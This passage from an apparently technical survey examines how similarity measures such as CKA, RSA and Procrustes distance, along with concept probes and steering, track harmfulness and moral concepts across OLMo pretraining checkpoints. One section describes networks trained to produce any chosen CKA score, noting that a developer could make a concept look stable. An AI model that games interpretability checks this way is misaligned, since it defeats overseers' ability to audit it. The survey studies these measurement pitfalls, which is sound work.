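Procrustes distance is the most consistent measure, never far behind the best one in the first three rows. The third row also suggests that a good measure should not always ignore differences between seeds. The models in that row had similar accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected some of this difference from activations on ordinary pairs alone. In the last two rows, they detected almost none of the corresponding differences. High similarity on ordinary prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how two checkpoints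 respond to unusual ones, such as jailbreaks.

### Changes that lower the score without losing the concept

The opposite error is a large drop in similarity when the concept is as readable as before. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how easily this can happen. Take a centred representation, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs (at most half) where they are, and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered version approaches

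ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / s) · √PR,

where m is the mean activation of the inputs that stayed put, s is the mean squared length of all the activation vectors, and PR is the participation ratio of the original.

In the four-prompt example, suppose the two harmless prompts move away from the two harmful ones along the harm axis. Then ρ is ½, m is (0, 1), s is 101 and PR is 1.02, so CKA approaches 0.01 as the shift grows. Yet harm becomes easier to read, and its direction keeps a cosine of 1 with the earlier harm direction. Even if harm grows only from ±1 to ±10, as strong as topic, CKA with the earlier checkpoint is 0.71 and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.45. By comparison, deleting harm altogether lowered CKA by only 0.00005.

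The drop in CKA reflects a real change in the distances between prompts, but it would be a mistake to read it as a sign that the model has lost or replaced the concept. Anyone who did so would date stabilisation too late whenever training kept strengthening a concept the model already had.

A single input can have the same effect. If two representations of 500 prompts differ on only one prompt, whose original activation has average length, and the participation ratio is 20, the formula gives a limit of √20/499, or 0.009. One prompt that produces a very large activation at one of the checkpoints could make the whole layer seem to have changed almost completely. Plotting the length of every activation vector is an easy way to spot this.

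Davari and colleagues confirmed the theorem on a nine-layer image classifier. They moved the activations of one class of images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell close to 0, although a single linear classifier still labelled over 90% of the images correctly in both versions. Moving the activations of one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but they had to be moved much farther.

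They then trained networks to produce whatever CKA values they wanted. The training objective penalised departures from the original network's outputs and from a target table of CKA scores between layers. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Accuracy was 85.5% when they pushed the similarity between all layers as high as possible, and 85.4% when they pushed it as low as possible. They could also make the table look like a Christmas tree or a carrot with little loss of accuracy. One network trained for high similarity had moved part of one class far away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

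Ordinary training has no such objective, and Davari and colleagues say that these problems may never arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained. A developer who wanted a concept to look stable, or a layer to look unchanged, could probably train for it.

CKA also falls when a representation gains activity unrelated to the inputs. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that if one of two otherwise identical representations gains strong random noise in extra dimensions, CKA falls to about √(PR/n), where PR is the participation ratio and n is the number of inputs. With a participation ratio of 20 and 500 prompts, CKA would be about 0.2.

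*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that linear CKA and RSA also respond to copies of a feature, just as they do to changes in its scale. If the later checkpoint represented harm in 100 identical coordinates of ±1, CKA would be 0.71, the same as when one coordinate grows to ±10.

### Confounds in RSA

RSA compares patterns of distances, and two systems can have the same pattern for different reasons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed this with image classifiers in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network on ordinary photographs and others on the same photographs with a single added pixel whose position revealed the category. The networks trained with the pixel learned to rely on it completely, classifying perfectly when it was there and at chance when it wasn't.

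In one version, Dujmović and colleagues positioned the pixels so that categories far apart in the ordinary network's activations also had pixels far apart in the image. On test images with the pixels, the network trained on this version had an RSA score with the ordinary network about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. When the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances, the score was much lower. In a comparison with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, a network that had learned to rely entirely on a small patch added to each image also matched the brain data as well as one trained on the unmodified images.

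Dujmović and colleagues describe a mimic effect, in which two systems that use different features have similar RDMs because the features are correlated across the inputs. In a related modulation effect, the score between the same two systems changes with the choice of inputs. They argue that ordinary categories in real data produce such correlations even when no experimenter adds them. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so a system that uses only texture and one that uses only shape may have much the same RDM.

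Harmful prompts have this kind of structure too. Requests about explosives and requests about firearms share vocabulary and involve similar kinds of harm. An early checkpoint that arranged prompts by vocabulary and a late one that arranged them by harm could therefore have very similar RDMs, which would make it look as if the concept of harm had formed early. The modulation effect makes it possible to check this by repeating the comparison on prompts that separate the two explanations, such as harmless questions full of alarming words and harmful ones in bland language. If the score drops sharply, vocabulary probably accounted for much of the original agreement.

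### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a statistical correction for one such confound, the similarity of the inputs. Two photographs with similar pixels usually produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, trained or not. On 20 images, the first layers of two networks whose weights were dominated by random noise had a CKA of 0.99, compared with only 0.95 for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

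The correction starts with the table K of similarities between inputs at one layer and a table K₀ of similarities between the raw inputs. It subtracts the part of K that K₀ predicts:

K′ = K − αK₀,

with α chosen by least squares. After the same step for the other network, and a small repair that keeps the tables valid for CKA, one computes CKA as usual. The random pair then scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair 0.72, which is the order one would expect.

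Cui and colleagues also tested the correction on a language model. They fine-tuned separate copies of XLM-RoBERTa on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. Because English makes up the largest share of the model's pretraining text, they expected copies trained on languages closer to English to stay closer to the pretrained model. Ordinary CKA slightly reversed this pattern, with a correlation of −0.23 between a language's closeness to English and the copy's similarity to the pretrained model. With corrected CKA, the correlation was 0.72. The correction added 0.37 seconds per layer for 3,000 sentences.

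The correction would also detect the deletion of the harm pattern if K₀ contained only topic, because subtracting topic leaves that pattern at the earlier checkpoint and nothing at the later one. But K₀ is hard to choose for text. Word overlap and a separate model's embeddings are both reasonable choices and could give different answers. Either may also remove part of the concept, since some words are signs of harm. Dujmović and colleagues add that regression can only remove confounds the researcher has thought of. Cui and colleagues say the correction helps mainly in early layers and when the comparison involves several kinds of data. They expect corrected and ordinary CKA to lead to similar conclusions on a single kind of data, so the correction may change little for a series of checkpoints on one fixed set of prompts.

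### No measure wins every test

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison so far, ran 24 measures through six tests on networks for text, images and graphs. Two tests check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can distinguish groups of models that trained on different labels, on different shortcuts (artificial cues that give away the answer) or with different amounts of altered data. The last checks whether a measure rates neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones.

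No measure ranked first in every domain. CKA ranked first overall for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, and RSA did not stand out. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure called distance correlation.

That recommendation rests on an average over the tests. The shortcuts test is probably the closest to tracking concepts, because it checks whether a measure can detect which feature a model relies on. For BERT on film reviews, CKA ranked only in the middle of the 24 measures on this test, scoring 0.38 out of a possible 1. Procrustes distance scored 0.43, RSA 0.47, and three measures based on nearest neighbours 0.64. Normalisation also mattered on the test with different labels, where Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when the matrices were first scaled to the same size and 0.86 when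 they weren't. All these results are for the last hidden layer of finished classifiers, and none of the tests followed a model through training.

RSA ranked first in a smaller study, *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), which compared 35 vision models from six families and tested how clearly each measure separates the families. The score was d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between them, divided by the typical spread. RSA had a d′ of 3.95, followed by a method that matches individual units (3.59), Procrustes (3.03) and linear regression from one model to the other (2.02). The study did not include CKA.

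The two rankings are compatible because the studies set different tasks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion assumes models in the same family should be alike, although models from different families may have converged. Telling a convolutional network from a transformer is also a very different task from detecting that one concept has changed inside one model. Ding and colleagues' deletion test and the shortcut test are better guides for that purpose, and neither favours CKA.

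### Does high similarity guarantee the same function?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity, which seems to support using the measures. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the answer that the other does, and representationally similar if the same is true of the input as a whole. Their proof assumes that the input determines the answer to any task, so two representations with the same information about the input must have the same information about the answer. Representational similarity isn't necessary because two checkpoints can both separate harmful from harmless prompts while differing in everything else.

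The deletion example, with a CKA of 0.99995 and a useless harm probe, does not contradict the theorem. In the proof, two representations are "similar" only if each can be recovered from the other without loss. Dropping the harm number turns the earlier checkpoint's representation into the later one's, but nothing at the later checkpoint can restore that number, so the theorem does not apply.

In practice, researchers have a similarity score rather than perfect equivalence. Almudévar and Ortega's score is the share of variance in each representation that the other can explain, using whichever direction is lower. In the deletion example, the earlier representation explains all the variance in the later one, but the later one explains only 400/404 of the variance in the earlier, so the score is 0.99. That would ordinarily count as very high, even though the harm concept is gone. Sufficiency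 holds at a score of exactly 1, but a score of 0.99 gives no assurance about a concept that accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

Their experiments do show that the guarantee often holds approximately. Across 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers, they tested function by stitching, which passes one network's activations through a fitted map into the remaining layers of another. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that the stitched network kept more than 95% of its accuracy. But the tasks used the image categories the networks had trained on, or broader groups of them, which likely account for much of the variance. A concept incidental to the training objective may account for little, so the result may not extend to it. They also did not test transformers.

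In many pairs, stitching also worked well in one direction and badly in the other. This asymmetry would expose the deletion. If a harm classifier fitted at the earlier checkpoint were given mapped activations from the later one, it would be right half the time, and the accuracy ratio would be 0.5. Testing only the opposite direction would miss the loss.

Another approach is to find the task on which two checkpoints agree least. Harvey and colleagues define a score for this worst case, alongside the average that gives CKA. The score is easy to compute, but after centring it never exceeds 0, even for a checkpoint compared with itself, because no linear readout of centred activations can reproduce a target that is the same for every prompt. The worst case is therefore uninformative without a list of the tasks that matter.

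### Remedies and what they cost

*Unraveling Syntax* notes that CKA does not identify which features two models share. Most remedies therefore focus the comparison on the concept being tracked, and they all need labelled prompts.

One way to restrict the comparison to the concept is to find the harm directions for several categories of harm, keep only the part of each activation that lies in the space they span, and compute the similarity there. With a single direction, each prompt has one score, and linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two checkpoints' scores. The directions should be found separately at each checkpoint, because a direction from one may miss the concept at the other. The prompts used to find them should not be used in the comparison. This method misses changes outside the chosen space and ignores scale, so linear CKA would still be 1 if every activation's component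 along a single harm direction shrank to 1% of its former size. The distance between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts should therefore be reported with the score.

**Comparing matched-pair differences.** Subtracting the activation of each harmless prompt from that of its harmful partner cancels whatever the two share. This method then applies the CKA formula to the differences without centring them, because centring would subtract the average difference, which is the concept direction. The table shows the results for four versions of the later checkpoint.

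| Later checkpoint | Can a linear probe read harm? | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | CKA formula on pair differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole space rotated | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harm ten times stronger | Yes | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Harm deleted | No | 0.99995 | 0.01 | Undefined, as all differences are 0 |
| Harm number reversed for prescriptions | No | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0 |

Only the last column agrees with the probe in every row. Real pairs are messier, because each difference contains the noise of two prompts and any difference in wording shared by all the pairs. A set of 500 prompts also yields only 250 differences, which makes finite-sample bias worse.

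**Rescaling the dominant dimensions.** In the example, dividing every column by its standard deviation gives topic and harm equal weight, and CKA after the deletion falls to 0.71. This works because each concept has its own column. If both concepts were spread over all the columns, as they usually are in a real model, rescaling would help much less.

Whitening, which equalises the variance in every direction, avoids that problem but turns CKA into a form of CCA. The measure then gives the faintest noise the same weight as the concept, and it needs more prompts than dimensions. Harvey and colleagues describe a compromise that replaces the penalty G in their decoding problem with (1 − α)C + αI, where C is the covariance matrix and I the identity. This gives CKA at α = 1 and CCA at α = 0. In the example, α = 0.5 lowers the score after the deletion to 0.89. Choosing α takes judgement, and its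 effect depends on the scale of the activations. Activations grow during pretraining, so they need normalising first, or the same α will behave more like CCA at later checkpoints.

Davari and colleagues recommend reporting several measures, which takes little computing time once the activations are on disk. But CKA, Procrustes distance and Pearson-based RSA all missed the deletion, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a particular concept is unchanged. A more useful set combines one whole-layer measure, one comparison of matched pairs, and two harm probes, one frozen and one refitted at each checkpoint. If CKA falls while both probes stay accurate, the layer has changed around the concept or the concept has become stronger. If CKA stays high while the refitted probe fails, the layer has lost a weak concept. Each measure will also give its own stabilisation date, so researchers should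 decide which one counts before they see the results.

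## Harmfulness and moral content across OLMo pretraining

Two studies from 2026 followed harmfulness and moral content through the pretraining of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Both used probes and concept directions, and neither computed RSA, CKA or Procrustes distance between checkpoints. In each study, a striking result largely disappeared when the researchers added a control.

### A harm probe that works before training

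Maruyama and Pace examined 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B in a report they posted on the forum LessWrong and describe as exploratory. Twenty-eight checkpoints come from the main pretraining stage, from the untrained network to step 900,000, and seven come from midtraining and long-document training. The last four are the finished base model and its SFT, DPO and final Instruct versions. They took harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset that sorts questions by type of harm, using the seven most common types: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. They took harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

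At every checkpoint, they computed one direction for each category and one for harm in general, all at layer 15. They chose that layer because it gave the highest AUROC in the Instruct model, a choice that favours late checkpoints. Even so, AUROC on held-out prompts from the same two datasets was already around 0.9 in the untrained network.

An untrained network gives every token its own random vector, and enough of that vector survives to layer 15 for a probe to detect which words are common in one dataset and rare in the other. By this test, the onset of harmfulness is step 0, before the network has learned anything about harm, and the score has almost no room to rise afterwards.

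Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had found the same weakness in finished models. Their harm probes scored above 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%. They then had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled most of these cleaned prompts harmful, which reduced their accuracy to between 8% and 37%. The probes also labelled as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. When asked directly, the same models judged at least 96% of prompts correctly, so the models could recognise harm even though the probes were relying on something else.

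### Rewritten and matched prompts

Maruyama and Pace first tried to remove the word cues by having a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. At early checkpoints, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. For violence and privacy it stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network, so some cue unrelated to meaning must have survived. That cue may have been length or punctuation, because they told the model to keep the training prompts' average length and punctuation when it rewrote harmful prompts, but not when it rewrote harmless ones.

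They then tested whether the directions ranked the original harmful prompts above Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts. The untrained network scored near chance, and AUROC rose fairly steadily with training, as expected for a concept that a model has to learn. When they paraphrased the cleaned, harmless prompts so that these no longer shared the harmful prompts' sentence structure, AUROC at early checkpoints went back up. Sentence structure can therefore reveal which prompts are harmful, just as vocabulary can, so a good control set has to match the harmful prompts in both.

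AUROC can rise even though Wang and colleagues' probes did badly on cleaned prompts, because accuracy depends on the threshold between harmful and harmless, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe fitted to tell harmful questions from Alpaca instructions might classify the bread question as harmful and still give the bomb question a higher score. Its accuracy on cleaned prompts would then be 0% and its AUROC 1. Such a probe would be useless as a filter, but its direction would still carry information about content.

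That information may concern only single words. "Bomb" and "bread" are different tokens, and training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. A trained model can therefore link "bomb" to the vocabulary of BeaverTails without representing the meaning of the whole request. The matched prompts show that the model had to learn something, but not that it learned more than the associations of individual words.

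A test with random labels gave another reason for caution. Maruyama and Pace swapped the harmful and harmless labels at random, recomputed the direction and scored it against the true labels, 20 times at each checkpoint. The mean AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the spread between runs grew considerably at later checkpoints, so a single random direction could score very high or very low. The chance baseline for a probe is therefore a range that widens during training, and an AUROC that is clearly above chance at step 1,000 might not be at step 900,000.

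For contrast, they ran the same analysis on true and false statements about cities. AUROC for truthfulness started lower and rose over pretraining, without the dips seen for harmfulness. So not every concept looks fully formed at the start. But the two datasets differ in how many surface cues they contain, so the comparison can't show that the model learns truth later than harm.

### Three blocks and a jump at SFT

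The report also measures the cosine between the general harm directions at every pair of checkpoints. The checkpoints fall into three groups: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining and the base model, and post-training. The cosine falls slowly as checkpoints within a group get further apart, but drops steeply between groups.

Unevenly spaced checkpoints can create such blocks, as an earlier section showed. Maruyama and Pace argue that spacing doesn't explain all of them here, because the boundaries fall inside groups of evenly spaced checkpoints. However, the main-stage samples stop at step 900,000, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* used a checkpoint of the same model from step 1,413,814, so more than a third of the main stage is missing from the table. Any change there would appear as a difference between two neighbouring samples.

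In every category, the largest single change came between the base model and the SFT version, and it largely persisted through DPO and the final Instruct model. The evaluation-awareness probes described earlier showed the same pattern in this model family, which makes the result more credible. Maruyama and Pace could not say how many training steps separate the base model from the SFT version, so they could not compare the rate of change with that of pretraining.

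Dating stabilisation would also require a noise threshold, such as the cosine between directions from two halves of the prompts, but the report does not give one. With 1,000 prompts per category, sampling noise is probably small compared with the drops between blocks, but it could matter within them. The safest conclusion is that the harm direction had not taken its lasting form before SFT.

### Did harm move, or did the whole layer move?

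All seven categories changed together. Their AUROC curves nearly overlap, and their cosine tables have almost the same blocks. The mean activation of each category moved most at the same few checkpoints, as did the mean activation of the harmless Alpaca prompts. If training had reorganised only the concept of harm, the harmless mean probably would not have jumped at the same time. The shared timing therefore suggests that training shifted representations across the whole layer, and the harm directions moved with them.

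Part of the synchrony comes from the design, though. Every category direction has the form

dₖ = mₖ − m₀,

where mₖ is the mean activation for category k and m₀ is the mean for the harmless prompts. All seven directions share essentially the same m₀. Suppose that between two checkpoints every mean moved independently of the others and by a similar amount. The changes in any two directions would still have a correlation of 0.5, because half the variance of each change would come from m₀.

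An experiment on OLMo-2 1B shows how strong this effect can be. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted probes for six non-moral concepts, including sentiment, verb tense and topic. The mean cosine between the probe directions was 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, and 0.53 when all six shared one set. Shared neutral sentences probably also inflate the similarity between Maruyama and Pace's harm categories, and using a separate matched set for each category would remove most of the inflation.

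The synchronised jumps in the class means don't have this problem, because each mean was measured separately. But they can't explain the three blocks by themselves. If training adds the same vector to every activation, all the class means jump but the differences between them stay the same. Uniform scaling changes a direction's length but not its cosines. A change in the whole layer can lower the cosine between a direction's earlier and later versions only if it rotates the space or stretches it unevenly.

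The cosine after Procrustes alignment, described earlier, would test for a shared rotation between two checkpoints on either side of a boundary. If it were as high as the cosine between two estimates from the same checkpoint, the harm direction would have moved with the rest of the layer. If it stayed low, either the harm direction would have changed relative to everything else, or the layer would have changed in a way that no rotation can describe. Maruyama and Pace leave this question open. They have released their directions and class means, but fitting the rotation would require running general text through the checkpoints again.

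Their results offer a partial answer, since a rotation leaves the angles between directions unchanged. The angles between the harm categories changed most before step 100,000 and were much more stable afterwards, while the directions kept turning, so the directions then turned largely together. A shared rotation of the whole layer would produce this, but the harm directions could also have moved together while the rest of the layer stayed still. At SFT, the privacy and hate speech directions moved closer to general harm. Rotation alone can't do that, so at least part of the SFT change was in how the categories relate to one another.

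### Reusing and steering with early directions

To test transfer, Maruyama and Pace took the direction from one checkpoint and measured its AUROC at all the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but got worse in post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and post-trained models. Directions from post-trained models also worked on pretraining checkpoints from about step 80,000 onward.

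This result limits how far the space can have rotated. A complete rotation would make a frozen direction from step 80,000 fail on the Instruct model, but after a partial rotation the direction could still be aligned well enough to rank the prompts.

The date of step 80,000 is less certain, because this test used the original prompts with all their wording cues. Even the direction from the untrained network reached a high AUROC at later checkpoints, although it can't have represented harm. The random-label scores also varied widely at those checkpoints, which suggests the same problem. Repeating the transfer test on the cleaned prompts would show whether the model's representation of harm changed at step 80,000, or only its representation of the cues.

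The steering experiment added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the Instruct model, which refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the output incoherent, and scaling them to the size of the activations did not give reliable control over refusals. From step 100,000, adding small amounts of the direction changed the refusal rate predictably, and directions from post-trained checkpoints had much stronger effects. Because so few checkpoints were tested, reliable steering could have begun anywhere between the previous checkpoint tested and step 100,000. The report also gives no results for random directions of the same length, so some of the effect may not be specific to harm.

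Steering towards harm made the model refuse much more often, sometimes on nearly every question, while steering away from it reduced refusals only modestly. Maruyama and Pace suggest that harmfulness is only one input to refusal. The refusal rate is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a direction represents harm, and a direction might represent harm before it can affect refusals. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona directions could steer the same model much earlier, from 0.22% of the way through pretraining.

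### From moral words to moral context

Orion Reblitz-Richardson's *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* looks more closely at the start of training, using 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. The last checkpoint is at step 36,000, after about 76 billion tokens. These checkpoints cover the first 2% of the main stage, which ends at step 1,907,359 according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026).

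The first set of prompts has 240 pairs of sentences that differ mainly in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then stayed there.

A second set tests whether the model uses context. Both sentences in a pair describe the same action, but a milder word changes its moral status. In one pair, someone lies to her parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" her brother. In another, someone gives the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. The set has 200 pairs, divided equally among four constructions that vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the people's roles.

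The study defines onset as the first checkpoint at which average accuracy reaches 70%. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier whose only input is which words are present.

| Probe | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
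| Grammatical word order and agreement | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The onsets in the second column come in exactly the order of the last column, with the datasets that words alone separate best coming first. They therefore may not show the order in which the model learned the four properties. Reblitz-Richardson treats the order as a description of how accessible each property is from vocabulary, and does not use it as evidence about moral understanding. The onset for moral context is also imprecise, ranging from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across four random splits of the data.

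Transfer between constructions provides better evidence. A probe is trained on three of the constructions and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of the deciding words. On the finished model, the probe was 85% accurate, compared with 60% for the classifier that uses only words. During training, transfer accuracy rose from 55% in the untrained network to 67% at step 2,000, passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82% around step 9,000. It passed 70% earlier than the ordinary probe's accuracy did, probably because the ordinary figure averages over all layers, including those where the distinction is weak.

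This result rules out a probe that has only memorised words. It doesn't fully rule out one that relies on how pleasant the words are, since "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all more positive than their counterparts. A trained network's word vectors can let a probe generalise pleasantness to new words, which a word-counting classifier can't do. Pleasantness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the bread example has the less pleasant word, "hungry", on the moral side and "wealthy" on the immoral one. A classifier based on the average of each checkpoint's own word vectors would be a stricter baseline. Harmfulness needs the same kind of test, because the cleaned prompts in the Olmo 3 study still differed from the harmful ones in their key words.

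### How much noise breaks the probe

Once a probe classifies nearly every prompt correctly, its accuracy can't show whether the concept is still changing. This is known as saturation. A flat accuracy curve near 100% is therefore weak evidence that a concept has stabilised. To see past the ceiling, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much random noise it takes to break the probe:

σ* = the smallest noise level σ at which accuracy falls below 60%.

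The procedure trains the probe on clean activations and tests it on activations with independent Gaussian noise added to every coordinate, at standard deviations σ from 0.1 to 100. A low σ* means the representation is fragile.

For a linear probe, σ* is closely related to the margin, a prompt's distance from the boundary between the two classes. Noise of size σ shifts that distance by a random amount with standard deviation σ, so a prompt at distance m stays on the correct side with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls to 60% when m/σ is about 0.25. If every prompt were at the same distance, σ* would therefore be about 4m, and it could keep rising as the margin grew, long after accuracy had reached 100%.

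The first results suggested a lot of change that accuracy didn't show. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, accuracy stayed near 95% while the average σ* fell from 18.3 to 4.7. At the end, late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones.

Both findings depend mainly on the scale of the activations. If every activation in a layer becomes ten times larger, the probe makes the same classifications, but breaking it takes ten times as much noise. In OLMo-2 1B, typical activation values are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones. Reblitz-Richardson therefore rescaled the activations in each layer at each checkpoint to the same typical size, refitted the probes and repeated the test. The ratio of σ* between late and early layers dropped to about 2. The decline over training also disappeared, as the average σ* was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

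The study describes this confound as strictly one between layers and concludes that unscaled noise levels remain valid for comparing checkpoints at a single layer, but its results suggest otherwise. Unscaled σ* fell at least threefold in early, middle and late layers, while the rescaled values did not fall. If activations at each layer had kept their size, both would have fallen. The activations must have shrunk between these checkpoints, so anyone using σ* to date stabilisation should rescale it even when following one layer.

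After rescaling, both the noise test and probe accuracy indicate that the representation of moral words changed little between steps 4,000 and 36,000. The test can still detect differences that accuracy does not. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step 1,000 checkpoint separately on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on non-moral text by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% for all three. The model trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, with a σ* of 1.37 after correction for scale, compared with 1.75 for fables and 1.87 for Darwin. The confidence interval for the difference between statements and fables barely excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91).

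The follow-up by Reblitz-Richardson used the same 37 checkpoints to measure the angles between six moral directions, such as care versus harm and loyalty versus betrayal. The mean cosine between directions rose from 0.06 in the untrained network to 0.31 at step 2,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then drifted down to 0.29 by step 36,000. Probe accuracy rose from 87% to 97% between steps 2,000 and 5,000, so the angles approached their later values while the probes were still improving. The late drift is small, given that each direction was estimated from 32 pairs of sentences.

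An earlier version of that analysis showed the mean cosine jumping between 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps. This happened because the run had stopped and resumed in batches, so the probes started from different random weights. Fixing the random seed removed the jumps and left the smooth accuracy curve unchanged. Someone looking for phases of training could easily have mistaken the jumps for real phases, so it is worth refitting the probes with several seeds before interpreting a sudden change.

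### What the controls mean for earlier work

Probing safety-related concepts throughout pretraining goes back at least to Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*. They fitted probes at every layer of 360 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model Amber, using datasets for truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and robustness. Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. They concluded that models can distinguish the opposing concepts in each area early in pretraining, and found a similar pattern in the original OLMo.

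The later studies make that conclusion less certain. Qian and colleagues do not report how well words alone would separate their datasets, so the early rise could reflect vocabulary, as it may for moral words in OLMo-2. The clearest case is the robustness dataset, where the probe had to detect randomly changed letter case in film reviews. This is a property of the spelling, and a model can represent odd spelling without being robust to it.

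The flat part of their curves is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the concepts had stabilised or that the probes had extracted all they could from those datasets. The rescaled noise test gives some support to stabilisation for moral words in OLMo-2, but nobody has run it on Amber.

Their steering results are stronger evidence that a useful truthfulness direction had formed by the middle of training. Steering the finished chat model with a direction from the halfway checkpoint raised its share of truthful answers from 39% to 73%, slightly more than using a direction from the chat model itself (70%). This shows that the direction transfers from that checkpoint, but not how early in training such transfer became possible.

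Qian and colleagues also used HSIC, the numerator of CKA, to compare each layer with the first layer and with the labels. Similarity to the first layer rose and then fell, while similarity to the labels mostly kept rising. They interpreted this as the model first fitting the data and then compressing it. Unlike CKA, HSIC is not normalised, so changes in the scale of the activations could produce part of this pattern, as they did in the noise test.

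### The dates side by side

The table gives the dates from the two 2026 studies. Percentages are of the main pretraining stage, which has 1,413,814 steps for Olmo 3 7B and 1,907,359 for OLMo-2 1B.

| Model and concept | Criterion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, harm | High AUROC on ordinary test prompts | Step 0 |
| | High AUROC on cleaned prompts | Gradual rise from chance |
| | Angles between harm categories mostly settled | By about step 100,000 (7%) |
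| | Frozen direction works after post-training | About step 80,000 (6%) |
| | Direction can steer the Instruct model | By step 100,000 (7%) |
| | Direction stops making large turns | After SFT |
| OLMo-2 1B, moral words | Accuracy reaches 70% | Step 1,000 (0.05%) |
| | Accuracy levels off | Step 4,000 (0.2%) |
| | Unscaled σ* levels off | Not by step 36,000 |
| | Rescaled σ* levels off | About step 4,000 (0.2%) |
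| OLMo-2 1B, moral context | Accuracy reaches 70% | Step 5,000 (0.3%) |
| | Transfer between constructions reaches 70% | Step 3,000 (0.2%) |
| | Transfer between constructions levels off | About step 9,000 (0.5%) |

The date at which harmfulness emerges in a single model can fall anywhere from before training to after SFT, depending on the criterion. A claim that harmfulness "emerges early" therefore means little unless it specifies the test and the prompts.

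The table can't show that OLMo models learn moral distinctions before harmfulness, because the two studies used different models, prompts and tests, and their checkpoints cover different parts of training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the main stage of Olmo 3 7B, which works out at 4.2 million per step. At that rate, the 76 billion tokens in the moral study correspond to about the first 18,000 steps of the harmfulness study, so changes like those around step 80,000 would fall outside the moral study's range.

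Both models also come from one developer, and the dates for each model come from a single training run, so we don't know how much the dates would vary with another seed. The harmfulness results come from one layer, which Maruyama and Pace selected using the same AUROC test whose scores wording cues had inflated. If the models represent harm most clearly at a different layer early in training, the dates for transfer and steering are too late.

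## When persona, truth and emotion directions form and begin to affect outputs

Maruyama and Pace found that harmfulness directions reliably steered the finished Olmo 3 7B only if they came from step 100,000 or later. In the same pretraining run, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a malice direction that worked by about step 3,000. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in how the two groups extracted and tested their directions. The persona study also shows that a direction can be useful long before its geometry settles. In studies of truth and emotion, it is less clear which happens first.

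### Persona vectors from text the model writes

A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose four: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. The method comes from work on chat models, where a system prompt tells the model to act out the trait. Base models don't follow such instructions, so the researchers had them continue a text about a character called Alex:

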